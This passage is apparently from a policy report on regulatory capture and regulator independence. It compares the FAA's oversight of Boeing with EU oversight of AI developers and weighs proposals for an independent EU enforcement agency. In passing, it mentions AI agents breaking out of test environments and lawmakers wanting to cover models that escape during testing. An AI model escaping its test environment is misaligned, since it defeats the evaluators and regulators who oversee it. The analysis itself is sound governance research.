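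Prosecutors, not the FAA, made these deals, and they did not make them to gain access to anything. The case still helps show how reliable a company's promise is when the only threat behind it is an old charge. When prosecutors needed to carry out that threat, more than five years after the crashes, they preferred another settlement. If a developer broke a commitment under the AI Act, the Commission might likewise have to fall back on the original case.

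### Captured or deceived

The committee's staff called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture", a term that researchers use in several ways. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally secure regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep competitors out or fix its prices, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. A few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. For example, Stigler found that the weight limits American states set for trucks in the 1930s tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and stricter where trucks competed more directly with the railways.

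This fits Boeing only loosely, because the FAA wasn't protecting the company from its competitor Airbus, and Boeing wanted less scrutiny rather than more regulation. Later theories focus on who holds the information. In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, lawmakers depend on an agency that sometimes learns things about a company that they can't see. Outright bribes are illegal, so the company has to use indirect favours, such as future jobs, which officials value at only a fraction k of what they cost the company. If the company gains G from the agency's silence, the most it can offer is worth kG to the officials. Lawmakers can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth more than kG to the officials, or by reducing what the company gains from silence.

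In the Boeing case, the authorized representatives correspond to the agency in the model, and the FAA corresponds to the lawmakers. The representatives knew about the ten-second test, and Boeing controlled their careers. The model also helps explain why trading enforcement for access to an AI model is tempting. Access can cost a developer little and be very valuable to an office that needs it, so k could be high without anyone receiving money.

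Regulators may be captured without any bargain. In 2014, the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, respect them or know them socially. Similarly, according to the FAA's draft survey, many employees believed that senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think that people allege capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask anyone who alleges it to explain what the public interest required and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They also ask for evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

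The 737 MAX case meets part of this test. The public plainly needed pilots to know about MCAS, and the 2013 meeting notes are good evidence of intent. Causation is harder to show, because much of the evidence is about Boeing keeping information from the FAA, and a regulator can be deceived without being captured. Decisions by FAA managers to overrule the agency's own experts are better evidence of capture, but the committee gave few examples, and managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule an expert. The evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing is much stronger than the evidence that it had adopted Boeing's interests as its own.

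The distinction affects the remedy. If the main problem was deception, it makes sense to punish the people responsible and require fuller disclosure. Dependence calls for a regulator with its own experts and sources of information. Carpenter and Moss's test requires intent, so it would also miss much of what Kwak describes, which can happen without it.

### Evidence from banking

Case studies can't show how common the problem is, because researchers choose them after something has gone wrong. Thomas Lambert, a finance researcher, tried to measure it across American commercial and savings banks in a 2019 paper in *Management Science*. He found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement actions against banks that lobbied than against banks that didn't. The Brussels think tank Bruegel cites this result in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) as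 evidence that political influence distorts enforcement.

The figure is a relative reduction. If regulators would otherwise act against 20 of every thousand banks that lobby, it implies that they would act against about 11.

Lambert found that lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than their peers, which counts against the innocent explanations that they are safer or that they use lobbying to give regulators useful information. A bank's decision to lobby may also depend on something that affects how regulators treat it, such as how soon it expects trouble. To address this, Lambert used factors that make lobbying more likely but should not otherwise affect enforcement. Researchers can argue that a factor meets that condition, but they can't fully prove it.

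The study is also a limited guide to AI because it measures lobbying, not giving a regulator something it needs for its work. Its counts of enforcement actions leave out private warnings, so regulators may have handled some lobbying banks informally and just as effectively. Bruegel had found no evidence by March 2026 that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, but it acknowledges that it is hard to prove a regulator should have opened a case when it did not.

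### Safeguards and their results

Congress had already tried the popular remedy of separating safety oversight from promotion. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, it removed the FAA's duty to promote air travel. The separation may have been useful, but it evidently did not stop the FAA from depending on Boeing's engineers, and the agency still approved the 737 MAX two decades later. The AI Office still has a similar double task of promoting and overseeing AI.

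After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law gives the FAA a say in who serves as an authorized representative and assigns FAA advisers to the representatives, so that they have someone outside the company to talk to. It also allows penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives' work, protects whistleblowers at manufacturers, and requires companies to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

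The results so far are mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. The Alaska Airlines accident a month earlier is a poor test of the law, because it was caused by bolts that workers had left out at the factory, and the law mostly concerned design. But the accident exposed weak oversight of production. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" and had paid too much attention to paperwork and too little to inspections.

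The FAA can also take delegated work back. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it began returning part of that work only in September 2025. The possibility of losing delegated work gives a company a reason to behave, provided the regulator keeps enough staff to do the work itself. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries that found larger agencies had better reputations for enforcement, although reputation is an indirect measure of quality.

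A second regulator may also help. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, examined American banks that state and federal supervisors inspect in turn on a fixed schedule, so differences in their ratings of the same bank mostly reflect the inspectors. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state ones. The study attributed the gap mainly to state officials' concern for the local economy and partly to their resources, and found no support for the idea that officials were hoping for jobs at the banks. In aviation, China, the EU and Canada were among those that grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

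Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would set the outcomes and audit the regulators, which would compete to develop better methods. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would oversee. The system could bring in skills that governments struggle to hire, but a private regulator that depends on AI companies for business has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an authorized representative who depends on an employer for promotion. The government would also need enough expertise to catch lenient regulators, and the proposal is meant to make up for its lack of expertise.

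Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would instead give a test less weight the more the tester depends on the company. He multiplies each hour of testing by a score for the tester's independence and another for the depth of access. In his illustrative numbers, full access to a model's internals scores 1 and ordinary customer access scores 0.2, so a hundred hours by a fully independent tester with customer access would count as 20. Mehta acknowledges that the weights are guesses, but a regulator that published such scores would make it harder for a company to present shallow testing as thorough.

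### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers, like Boeing, know much more about their products than their regulator does, and they decide how to describe a change. To avoid attention, Boeing presented MCAS as part of an old system. The code of practice's exemption from outside testing gives signatories a similar reason to describe a major change as a small update. Outside testers also depend on the developer, as Boeing's representatives depended on Boeing, though the code protects the testers against retaliation.

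However, the AI Office has not handed its legal powers to developers' employees, and the Commission must check the independence of any expert it appoints. In these respects, the AI Office is in a better position than the FAA was.

The main difference between aviation and AI oversight is that an aircraft needs a certificate before an airline can fly passengers in it, while an AI model needs no licence before sale. The FAA could have stopped the 737 MAX by refusing to certify it, and every question it asked could delay Boeing. When the AI Office asks questions, the model normally stays on sale, so a slow or hesitant office is little problem for the developer. However, the AI Office has not approved the models it supervises, so its own reputation is less at stake when one of them causes harm.

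The FAA has much stronger powers than the Commission, but they did not help because officials can't refuse a certificate over a danger they have never heard of. The Commission's formal demands have the same limit.

Aviation regulators also have better ways than AI regulators to find out what went wrong after an accident. Crashes are public, planes carry flight recorders, and independent investigators publish the causes. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the developer usually holds the logs.

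That makes direct contact with people inside the companies especially valuable. Boeing's representatives had concerns that never reached the FAA. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It is less clear how much that protection would help an engineer in San Francisco, where several leading developers are based.

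## What independence EU law demands of AI authorities

EU judges have mostly dealt with regulators that have to worry about what their own government thinks, rather than regulators that depend too much on a company, as the Federal Aviation Administration did. The judges' strictest rulings protect the independence of data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law against companies and public bodies. EU law gives AI authorities much less protection, except where they oversee uses such as policing, and it has no specific rule on the independence of the AI Office.

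### The strictest standard: data protection

A 1995 directive required every member state to have data protection authorities that act "with complete independence". Germany took this to mean independence only from the organisations they supervised. Its regional governments could scrutinise the authorities that oversaw private companies, and could in principle cancel and replace their decisions. The Commission sued Germany and won at the Court of Justice in *Commission v Germany* (2010).

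Germany argued that the scrutiny only ensured that the authorities obeyed the law. The judges accepted that this might be its aim, but held that the risk of political influence was enough to breach the directive. Officials might practise "prior compliance", deciding cases the way they expect their superiors would like without being told to. The authorities also had to be above any suspicion of partiality, because they guard a fundamental right.

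The Court gave several reasons why a government might not be objective. It may process the data itself in partnership with a company, or favour companies that matter to the regional economy. It may also find access to databases useful, for instance to collect taxes. This last reason applies fairly directly to governments that want access to AI models. The Court did not ask for evidence that any German government had actually failed to be objective.

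Germany's best argument was that democracy requires ministers to control officials who can interfere with people's rights, because voters elect parliament and parliament holds ministers to account. The judges replied that an authority can be independent of ministers and still be under democratic control. Parliament or the government can appoint its heads, legislators can define its powers and require it to report to them, and courts can review its decisions.

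Austria had already banned instructions. Its authority had six members with five-year terms, and nobody could tell them how to decide a case. In the Court of Justice's *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the judges called this essential but not sufficient. They objected to three other arrangements:

- A federal official ran the authority's daily business, and his superior in the civil service could influence his promotion.
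- The authority's office consisted of staff from the Federal Chancellery, which the authority was supposed to supervise.
- The chancellor had an unconditional right to information about every aspect of the authority's work.

The staff mattered because the members could hold other jobs and relied heavily on the office. But the Court did not require a separate budget. A ministry may fund the authority, as long as the way it supplies money and staff does not stop the authority from acting independently.

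András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in 2008 for a six-year term. At the end of 2011, almost three years early, Hungary abolished his post and gave the work to a new authority under a different head. It argued that it was free to reorganise the institution. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice agreed, but said Hungary had to let him serve his full term. Otherwise a government could remove a regulator it disliked by redesigning the office, and regulators who knew this would have a reason to avoid displeasing the government.

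### Energy regulators

The data protection rulings rest partly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires an independent authority for personal data. The Charter has no such requirement for energy regulators, but the Court has been almost as strict about their independence. In Germany the federal government set the method for calculating the tariffs that companies pay to use electricity and gas networks, and the Federal Network Agency applied it. Agence Europe's *Market liberalisation, Germany condemned by Court of Justice for incomplete transposition* (2021) reports that in September 2021 the Court ruled in case C-718/18 that the agency lacked the full discretion over tariffs that EU directives required. According to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, the regulator must be independent of the national legislator as well as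 the government.

The law firm Becker Büttner Held warned that such broad independence could turn the agency into a "super-agency" that largely sets and applies its own law, according to Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*. The same concern would arise with an AI regulator, particularly one that decides both which risks are acceptable and whether a company has broken a rule.

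The case supports independent AI authorities less than it first appears to. The judges enforced energy directives that expressly forbid regulators to take instructions from governments and list the tasks that belong to the regulator. They did not hold that every regulator set up under EU law must be free from ministers.

### What the AI Act asks of national authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 70 AI Act*). Their members must avoid any action incompatible with their duties. The article does not forbid the authorities from taking instructions from a minister, nor does it protect their heads from dismissal.

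Lawyers could read Article 70's independence requirement strictly. In the German data protection case, the Court said that a public body's independence normally means that it can act completely freely, without instructions or pressure, and it said this before considering what the word "complete" added. On that reading, a minister who tells an AI authority to drop a case breaks Article 70, whether or not the article mentions instructions.

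However, the Court then relied on the word "complete" to reject Germany's position, and that word does not appear in Article 70. Article 70's phrase about acting without bias comes from the EU's general rules on product safety checks, which inspectorates inside ministries often carry out. Two years before the AI Act, legislators had required national platform regulators to act with "complete independence" and banned instructions in the Digital Services Act, so they evidently could have written the stronger rule into Article 70. Article 70 most likely forbids biased decisions but allows a government to give the job to one of its own agencies.

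Article 74(8) sets a much higher standard for AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the justice system and democratic processes, including biometric systems such as face recognition. Member states must put these uses under either a data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in the EU's 2016 directive on police data. Among other things, the authority must have its own staff and may not take instructions. Its members must serve terms of at least four years, and the state may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the requirements of the job. The authority must also have a separate public budget, which the Court had not required of Austria.

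The higher standard makes sense because the government is often the user in these cases. A supervisor who depends on the minister responsible for the police is badly placed to tell the police to switch off a system.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the EU signed it. Article 26 requires each party to have oversight mechanisms that work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. This requirement is closer to Article 70 of the AI Act than to the data protection standard, since it neither bans instructions nor protects terms of office. It would bind the EU as a party, which might give critics of the AI Office an argument. But it leaves parties a lot of choice over how to organise oversight, and the EU expects to meet it mainly through the AI Act.

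### Italy's two agencies

Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave most of the oversight work to two government agencies. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) deals with the bodies that certify AI systems, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) carries out inspections and imposes penalties. The prime minister appoints ACN's director general and can dismiss him. Both agencies must also promote AI, although ACN must do so only in cybersecurity. Financial supervisors kept responsibility for their own sector.

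The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, had asked for the job in March 2024, citing its independence. In November 2024 the Commission sent Italy an opinion on the draft law. Italian press reports describe its objection about independence as fairly narrow. The Commission reminded Italy that authorities overseeing AI in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes need the same independence that data protection authorities need under the police data directive. If the reports are accurate, the Commission was not objecting to government agencies in general. Parliament kept the two agencies.

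The Commission's position fits the text of the Act. Article 70 is loose enough that ACN can probably supervise a program that sorts job applications. It is hard to see how ACN could supervise police face recognition, because the prime minister could dismiss the person in charge of checking a system his own government uses. After the Hungarian case, nobody would need to show that he had threatened to do so.

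Italy could fix this by assigning these uses to the Garante by decree, since its law leaves the Garante's existing powers in place and lets the government settle the details that way. Other countries that prefer a single AI agency face the same choice between assigning the sensitive uses to another body and giving the whole agency the protection that the police data directive requires.

The Act's looser standard also leaves a gap in the oversight of the most capable AI. A cybersecurity agency that wants early use of a powerful model for defence would have a motive to be lenient with its developer, much like the governments in the German case. Article 74(8) wouldn't help, because it applies only to systems with certain listed uses, and a government's wish to obtain a model is not one of them.

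### The AI Office

The Commission holds member states to standards that do not apply to its own office:

| Body | Standard of independence | Can political leaders give it instructions on a case? | Does its head have a protected term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | "Complete independence" | No | Yes, at least four years |
| Energy regulators | Independent of government and industry | No | Yes, five to seven years |
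| National AI authorities, most uses | "Independently, impartially and without bias" | The Act does not expressly forbid it | No |
| National AI authorities, policing and similar uses | Same conditions as data protection | No | Yes, at least four years |
| AI Office | Only the Commission's own independence | Yes, commissioners can | No |

If the Court applied its Austrian ruling to the AI Office, the office would probably fail on all three points. Its director is a Commission official whose superiors can assess her and move her to another post. Its staff belong to the department for digital policy. No rule limits what the commissioner may ask about its cases. But the ruling interpreted a directive on personal data addressed to member states, so it gives critics no legal basis for challenging how the Commission organises its own staff.

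Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, found very few rules that would fill the gap. Neither the Act nor the decision that set up the AI Office defines how much operational autonomy the office has. The Act requires member states to give their AI authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure, but has no such requirement for the AI Office. They think this is probably because the office can draw on its department's resources. This works while the department wants a strong office, but it also lets the department weaken the office by moving staff elsewhere.

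The Commission's own status protects the AI Office. Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government or other body. EU staff rules impose a similar duty on officials.

There is a reasonable argument that this suffices. The Treaty's wording is about as strong as that of the data protection standard, and it ranks above any clause that legislators could have put in the AI Act. The Commission has enforced competition law on this basis for decades and has fined American technology companies billions of euros. In *Schindler* (2013), a case about a lift manufacturers' cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may both investigate and fine a company because judges can fully review the result. The commissioners adopt major decisions together, and the European Parliament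 can force all of them to resign.

The opposing argument is that pressure can come from within the Commission. The Treaty protects the Commission from outsiders, but it doesn't protect the officials who test models from commissioners who want the companies' help. Commissioner Virkkunen is responsible both for enforcing the Act and for Europe's technological strength. The Commission also has the kind of interest that worried the judges in the German case, because it wants ENISA to have the best models and is considering buying advanced models jointly with member states. An official who knows this may practise prior compliance without receiving any instruction.

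Judicial review doesn't solve that problem, because a company can challenge a fine but outsiders can rarely challenge a decision not to open a case. Novelli and colleagues add that the office's advice to the Commission is opaque, so outsiders can struggle to find out why the Commission made a particular choice. They want better records of what the office contributed. The Treaty and the courts therefore protect companies from unfair treatment by the Commission much better than they protect the public from lenient enforcement.

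That strengthens the second argument on the question of trading enforcement for access, though it does not show that the Commission has made such a trade. The Commission could close some of the gap without a new law. A 2019 directive forbids national competition authorities to take instructions on particular cases, but lets governments set general policy. The Commission could write the same division into its 2024 decision on the AI Office. Commissioners would still set priorities and adopt fines, but would have to put in writing any instruction to start, delay or drop an evaluation. This would be a weaker guarantee than a statute, because the Commission can change its decision whenever it likes.

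### The scientific panel

The Act sets stricter independence rules for some of the outside experts who help the AI Office than for the office itself. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not take instructions from anyone in carrying out their tasks. The panel's alerts about dangerous models allow the Commission to use its powers but do not oblige it to.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members and requires at least four-fifths of them to come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. While they serve, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, but somebody could leave a developer shortly before joining. Members must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close family, and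 the Commission must publish the declarations.

The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The Commission appoints its members for renewable two-year terms, which gives members who want to stay a reason to avoid antagonising it. It also appoints the chair, after the panel recommends one. The AI Office and the Commission's science service run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and proposes the rules of procedure. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they would apparently not be paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

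This resembles the Austrian arrangement, where part-time members relied on staff who worked for someone else. The comparison is limited because the panel advises but does not decide cases. But its alerts are one of the few ways an outsider can push the Commission to act, and they are most useful when the office would rather wait.

An alert needs the support of a majority of members, which would be 31 on a full panel. Asking the Commission to demand information from a provider takes the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office can still refuse on grounds such as necessity or confidentiality. Some threshold is reasonable, because an alert could seriously harm a company. However, only the office can send the panel's questions to a company, so an office that wanted to avoid conflict with a company could leave the panel short of evidence.

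The Commission must publish the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague, and if officials read it broadly, it might cover an opinion that complicated talks with a developer over access.

### Hired evaluators

The outside experts the Commission hires to test models can come from an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or public procurement. The Commission checks at least the previous 12 months for contracts between these experts and AI companies, but it only has to "take into account" what it finds, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

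In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute thought the draft rules too weak. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) compared them with the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests going back five years. Uuk also pointed out that an evaluator may depend on a developer not only through contracts but also for research funding, computing power or a seat on an advisory board.

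The regulation that the European Commission adopted in July met some of his requests:

| What the institute asked for | What the final text does |
|---|---|
| No current ties to any provider, including funding, computing access and advisory roles | Requires independence throughout, but lists only ownership, governance, management, staff, resources and contracts |
| From August 2028, automatic exclusion for a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months | The Commission weighs such ties and decides |
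| Public declarations covering three years and close family | Requires a declaration that covers close family, but sets no period and does not require publication |
| A 12-month ban on jobs or other ties with providers afterwards | Nothing |
| A duty to remove an expert whose independence is compromised | The Commission "may" end the appointment |

The declaration is the clearest improvement, because Uuk had complained that the draft did not require one. The regulation does not explain the word "resources", which might also cover free computing power from a developer.

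The institute wanted looser rules than the Commission adopted on one point. It proposed that until August 2028 people could become evaluators straight from AI companies, with no restriction based on their past. Few others have the skills, and Uuk thought experience at a developer could be an asset. The concession is sensible, since an evaluator who has never worked on an advanced model may not know where to look. It also makes a rule on the jobs evaluators take afterwards more important, because many who come from the industry will expect to go back.

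That makes the lack of a ban on later jobs the most serious gap. Uuk warned that experts might write favourable assessments to secure future employment, the kind of indirect favour described in economists' models of capture. An evaluator could test a model in March, find little wrong with it and join its developer in April without breaking any rule in the regulation's articles on experts. Some good candidates would refuse a short contract if a ban closed off their best employers for a year. The Commission could reduce this problem by limiting the ban to the company whose model the expert had tested, or by paying for the waiting period.

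The same regulation does more to track the later jobs of a company's outside advisers than those of the Commission's own evaluators. When the Commission prepares a fine, it can show confidential files to lawyers and technical experts hired by the company. Any of them who takes a job with that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must promptly inform the Commission. This rule protects trade secrets and does not ban the job, but the Commission could easily have required its own evaluators to report such moves too.

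The rules on objections have a similar weakness. A provider can tell the Commission that an expert is not independent, and the Commission may remove the expert if the provider's evidence is "manifestly and unequivocally" convincing. This high bar helps prevent providers from using objections to get rid of demanding testers. But a provider has no reason to object to an evaluator who is too friendly. Rivals, campaign groups and the expert's colleagues might, but the regulation gives them no right to object, and without a published declaration they may not know there is anything to object to.

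## The proposal to move enforcement out of the Commission

Stricter rules for hired experts would still leave commissioners in charge of every case against an AI developer, and some critics want to take those cases away from them. In March 2026 Bruegel recommended moving the Commission's enforcement powers under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to an independent agency, but not yet its powers under the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms, such as Google's and Apple's. In September, *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) went further and proposed a single agency that would also supervise AI developers. Kai Zenner advises Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen is an independent analyst.

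### Pressure from two directions

Bruegel worries that the Commission has become too political to be a good enforcer, because it now runs trade policy and tries to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Bruegel cites several cases in which the Commission yielded to the United States. In July 2021 the Commission suspended work on a digital levy after American tariff threats. In 2024 it dropped rules meant to shield European cloud data from foreign courts, after the US threatened to exclude European companies from government contracts.

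Both were decisions about what the rules should be, so they are only indirect evidence of how the Commission enforces rules it already has. Zenner and Koomen's paper offers more direct evidence. They write that the Commission delayed its DMA decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after tariff threats, and that in early 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a Google fine that officials had already prepared. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, mentions media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, lobbied in 2025 to delay an antitrust penalty against Google because he feared it would endanger a trade truce with Washington.

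The AI Act has come under similar pressure. In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the code of practice, Brando Benifei told Fortune (2025) that he thought there was pressure from the United States. Zenner and Hallensleben write in *Don't abandon our values* that Washington had reportedly asked Brussels to stop enforcing the Act altogether.

Bruegel also fears the opposite bias, in which the Commission favours European companies by punishing foreign ones too harshly. The DMA's idea of "fairness" and the AI Act's idea of "systemic risk" are vague enough to allow this. As evidence of a protectionist mood, Bruegel counted how often the phrase "protect European" appeared in the Commission's documents on digital policy, and found that the average rose from four times a year in 2000–2019 to 48 in 2020–2025. This is thin evidence, because the phrase could come before "consumers" or "children",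 and the Commission has also written much more about technology since 2020. The evidence of American pressure is much stronger.

### Whether independent agencies do better

Several studies suggest that politics can distort enforcement. Besides the study of American banks that lobbied their regulators, Bruegel cites a 2018 paper by Jana Fidrmuc and colleagues, who found that authorities were less likely to challenge a merger if the buyer had lobbied beforehand. In 2020 Mihir Mehta and colleagues found that mergers received more favourable reviews in the districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on committees overseeing antitrust.

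There is less evidence that independence solves the problem. The 30-country study by Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty found that formally independent competition authorities, like larger ones, had better reputations. But countries that protect their regulators may also be better governed in other ways, which could explain part of the result. A 2022 review by Koop and Jacint Jordana found that studies of utility and financial regulators reported either a significant benefit or none. Tay-Cheng Ma found in 2010 that independence improved competition enforcement, but not where governments kept some control in practice. Mattia Guidi confirmed this in 2015.

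Bruegel acknowledges that the evidence is limited but concludes that an agency "would greatly improve" the EU's digital enforcement. The studies support the weaker claim that an agency would probably help if politicians really lost control of it.

### The tariff game

Bruegel's argument about American pressure relies on a simple game. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against American companies, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. Suppose that the EU gains 2 from enforcing and the US loses 1. A trade war costs the EU 5 and the US 3. The outcomes are then:

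| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −3, US −4 | EU 2, US −1 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

If neither side can make a credible threat, the EU should enforce whatever the US does, because 2 is better than 0 and −3 is better than −5. The US should avoid tariffs whatever the EU does, because −1 is better than −4 and 0 is better than −3. The EU therefore enforces and the US imposes no tariffs, giving the EU 2 and the US −1.

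Suppose the US convinces the EU that the US will impose tariffs whenever the EU enforces, and only then, even though this hurts the US too. The EU must choose between −3 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it stops enforcing. If the EU isn't sure that the threat is real, it should enforce as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 40%, because its expected gain from enforcing is 2 minus 5 times that chance.

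An independent agency would consider only the gain of 2 from enforcement, so it would enforce whether or not the US threatened tariffs. The US could then impose the tariffs and end up at −4, or drop the threat and end up at −1. Since tariffs wouldn't change the agency's decision, Bruegel expects the US to back down eventually. The threat works on the Commission because the Commission can give in, while an agency that doesn't handle trade has no reason to.

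In the meantime, however, the EU does worse if the US retaliates anyway, getting −3 instead of the 0 it would have got if the Commission had given in. If each round lasts a year and the US retaliates only in the first, the EU needs another year and a half of enforcement without tariffs to make up the loss. Creating an agency is therefore a bet that the US will stop fairly soon. Bruegel points to Britain, where the State Department threatened retaliation in January 2026 over an investigation of X by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Bruegel calls the threat empty because the British government can't control Ofcom's investigations, but it published this judgement less than two months after the threat, too early to know whether it was right.

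### What the result depends on

The game assumes that tariffs hurt the US and that Washington would impose them only to stop enforcement. But American politicians may also want tariffs for revenue or votes. If tariffs are coming anyway, the EU should enforce, because its payoff is −3 if it does and −5 if it doesn't. Benifei made much the same argument about the code of practice when he said that concessions to the Trump administration "would never be enough". If he is right, the Commission can justify enforcing the rules without an agency once it accepts that giving in won't help.

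Bruegel also assumes that nobody in the EU can make the agency give in. Governments and the European Parliament could still weaken the law or cut the agency's budget, so Washington could put pressure on them instead. Such pressure has worked before, on the levy and the cloud rules.

The US could also retaliate without tariffs, through an order like the one that shut off Anthropic's newest models in June, which might cost the US much less than a trade war. If the order also covered models that an AI agency needed to test, it would disrupt the agency's own work and give it a reason to hold back on enforcement.

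Finally, the game assumes enforcement is good for the EU, so it cannot show that an agency would avoid unfairly harsh treatment of foreign companies.

In July 2026 the Commission enforced the DMA despite a threat like the one in the game. It fined Google €460 million over its search engine and €430 million over its app store, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had warned the EU to stop, and that new American tariffs were expected the next day. The US imposed the tariffs, officially because the EU and other countries had not done enough to block imports made with forced labour. Hours later President Trump threatened a tariff investigation over the fines, according to DW (2026).

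The Commission may have doubted the threat, or expected tariffs whatever it did. The pressure could still have affected the size of the fines. Crofts (2026), in *Google’s EU digital fines point to delicate balancing act on US tech*, thought they looked calibrated to avoid talk of a record fine. If the search fine was the one von der Leyen had reportedly held back, pressure delayed it by several months but did not stop it. An outsider who looked only at whether the Commission eventually acted would miss any effect on the size or timing of the fines.

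### Why platforms first and AI later

Bruegel weighs the benefit of independence against what the Commission would lose if its enforcers left. It thinks independence would help DSA enforcement most, because the law affects online speech and so attracts the most political pressure. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee have called the DSA a "foreign censorship threat", and Poland's president vetoed the national law implementing it in January 2026. The DSA's duties are also fairly settled, and the Commission has published guidelines that leave enforcers less discretion.

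DMA enforcers, by contrast, work closely with the Commission's competition officials, and separating them could lead two authorities to punish a company for the same conduct.

Bruegel objects to moving enforcement of the AI Act out of the Commission because the law keeps changing. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, before the Act fully applied. AI Office staff help to write such proposals, and Bruegel expects the drafting to suffer if they leave the Commission. It accepts that an agency might make sense once the law is stable.

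The amendments became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and members of the European Parliament already want another change, to cover models that escape during testing. The law is still unsettled, which is a reason to keep experts close to the people who write it, but that doesn't explain why commissioners should decide whether to fine OpenAI. Bruegel's answer is that the Commission might ignore experts who work elsewhere. That is a real risk, but lawmakers could require the Commission to consult those experts.

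Bruegel's ranking of the three laws by political pressure may also be out of date. Bruegel wrote it before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the Commission could fine AI developers. The Commission is now considering proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, so the AI Act could soon be as exposed to political pressure as the DSA.

### How much an agency may decide

EU law limits the powers an agency can hold. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The ruling protects the balance of power set up by the Treaties and ensures that judges can check how a body uses its powers.

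The Court relaxed this limit in 2014. After the financial crisis, lawmakers had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling, which means selling shares one doesn't own in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much political discretion. The Court disagreed in case C-270/12 because lawmakers had attached detailed conditions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), ESMA could act only if:

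- markets or financial stability were under threat, with effects across borders;
- national authorities had done nothing or too little;
- it had considered whether its measure would work and what harm it might do;
- it consulted the EU's financial risk board and notified the national authorities;
- it reviewed the measure at least every three months.

European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014) adds that the Court accepted Article 114 of the Treaty, the usual basis for single-market laws, as a basis for giving an agency power over individual companies. The AI Act has the same basis, so lawmakers could probably create an AI agency without changing the Treaties.

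Many of the AI Office's tasks would probably pass this test. An agency could demand documents, test a model, and fine a company for refusing access or giving false answers. Bruegel goes further and treats the AI Act as product regulation that leaves its enforcer little discretion. That is doubtful for the most capable models, and Bruegel acknowledges in a footnote that the duty to reduce systemic risk may involve some discretion. There is no settled measure of how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable. An order to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses use would also have far greater consequences than a short-selling ban that ESMA had to review every three months.

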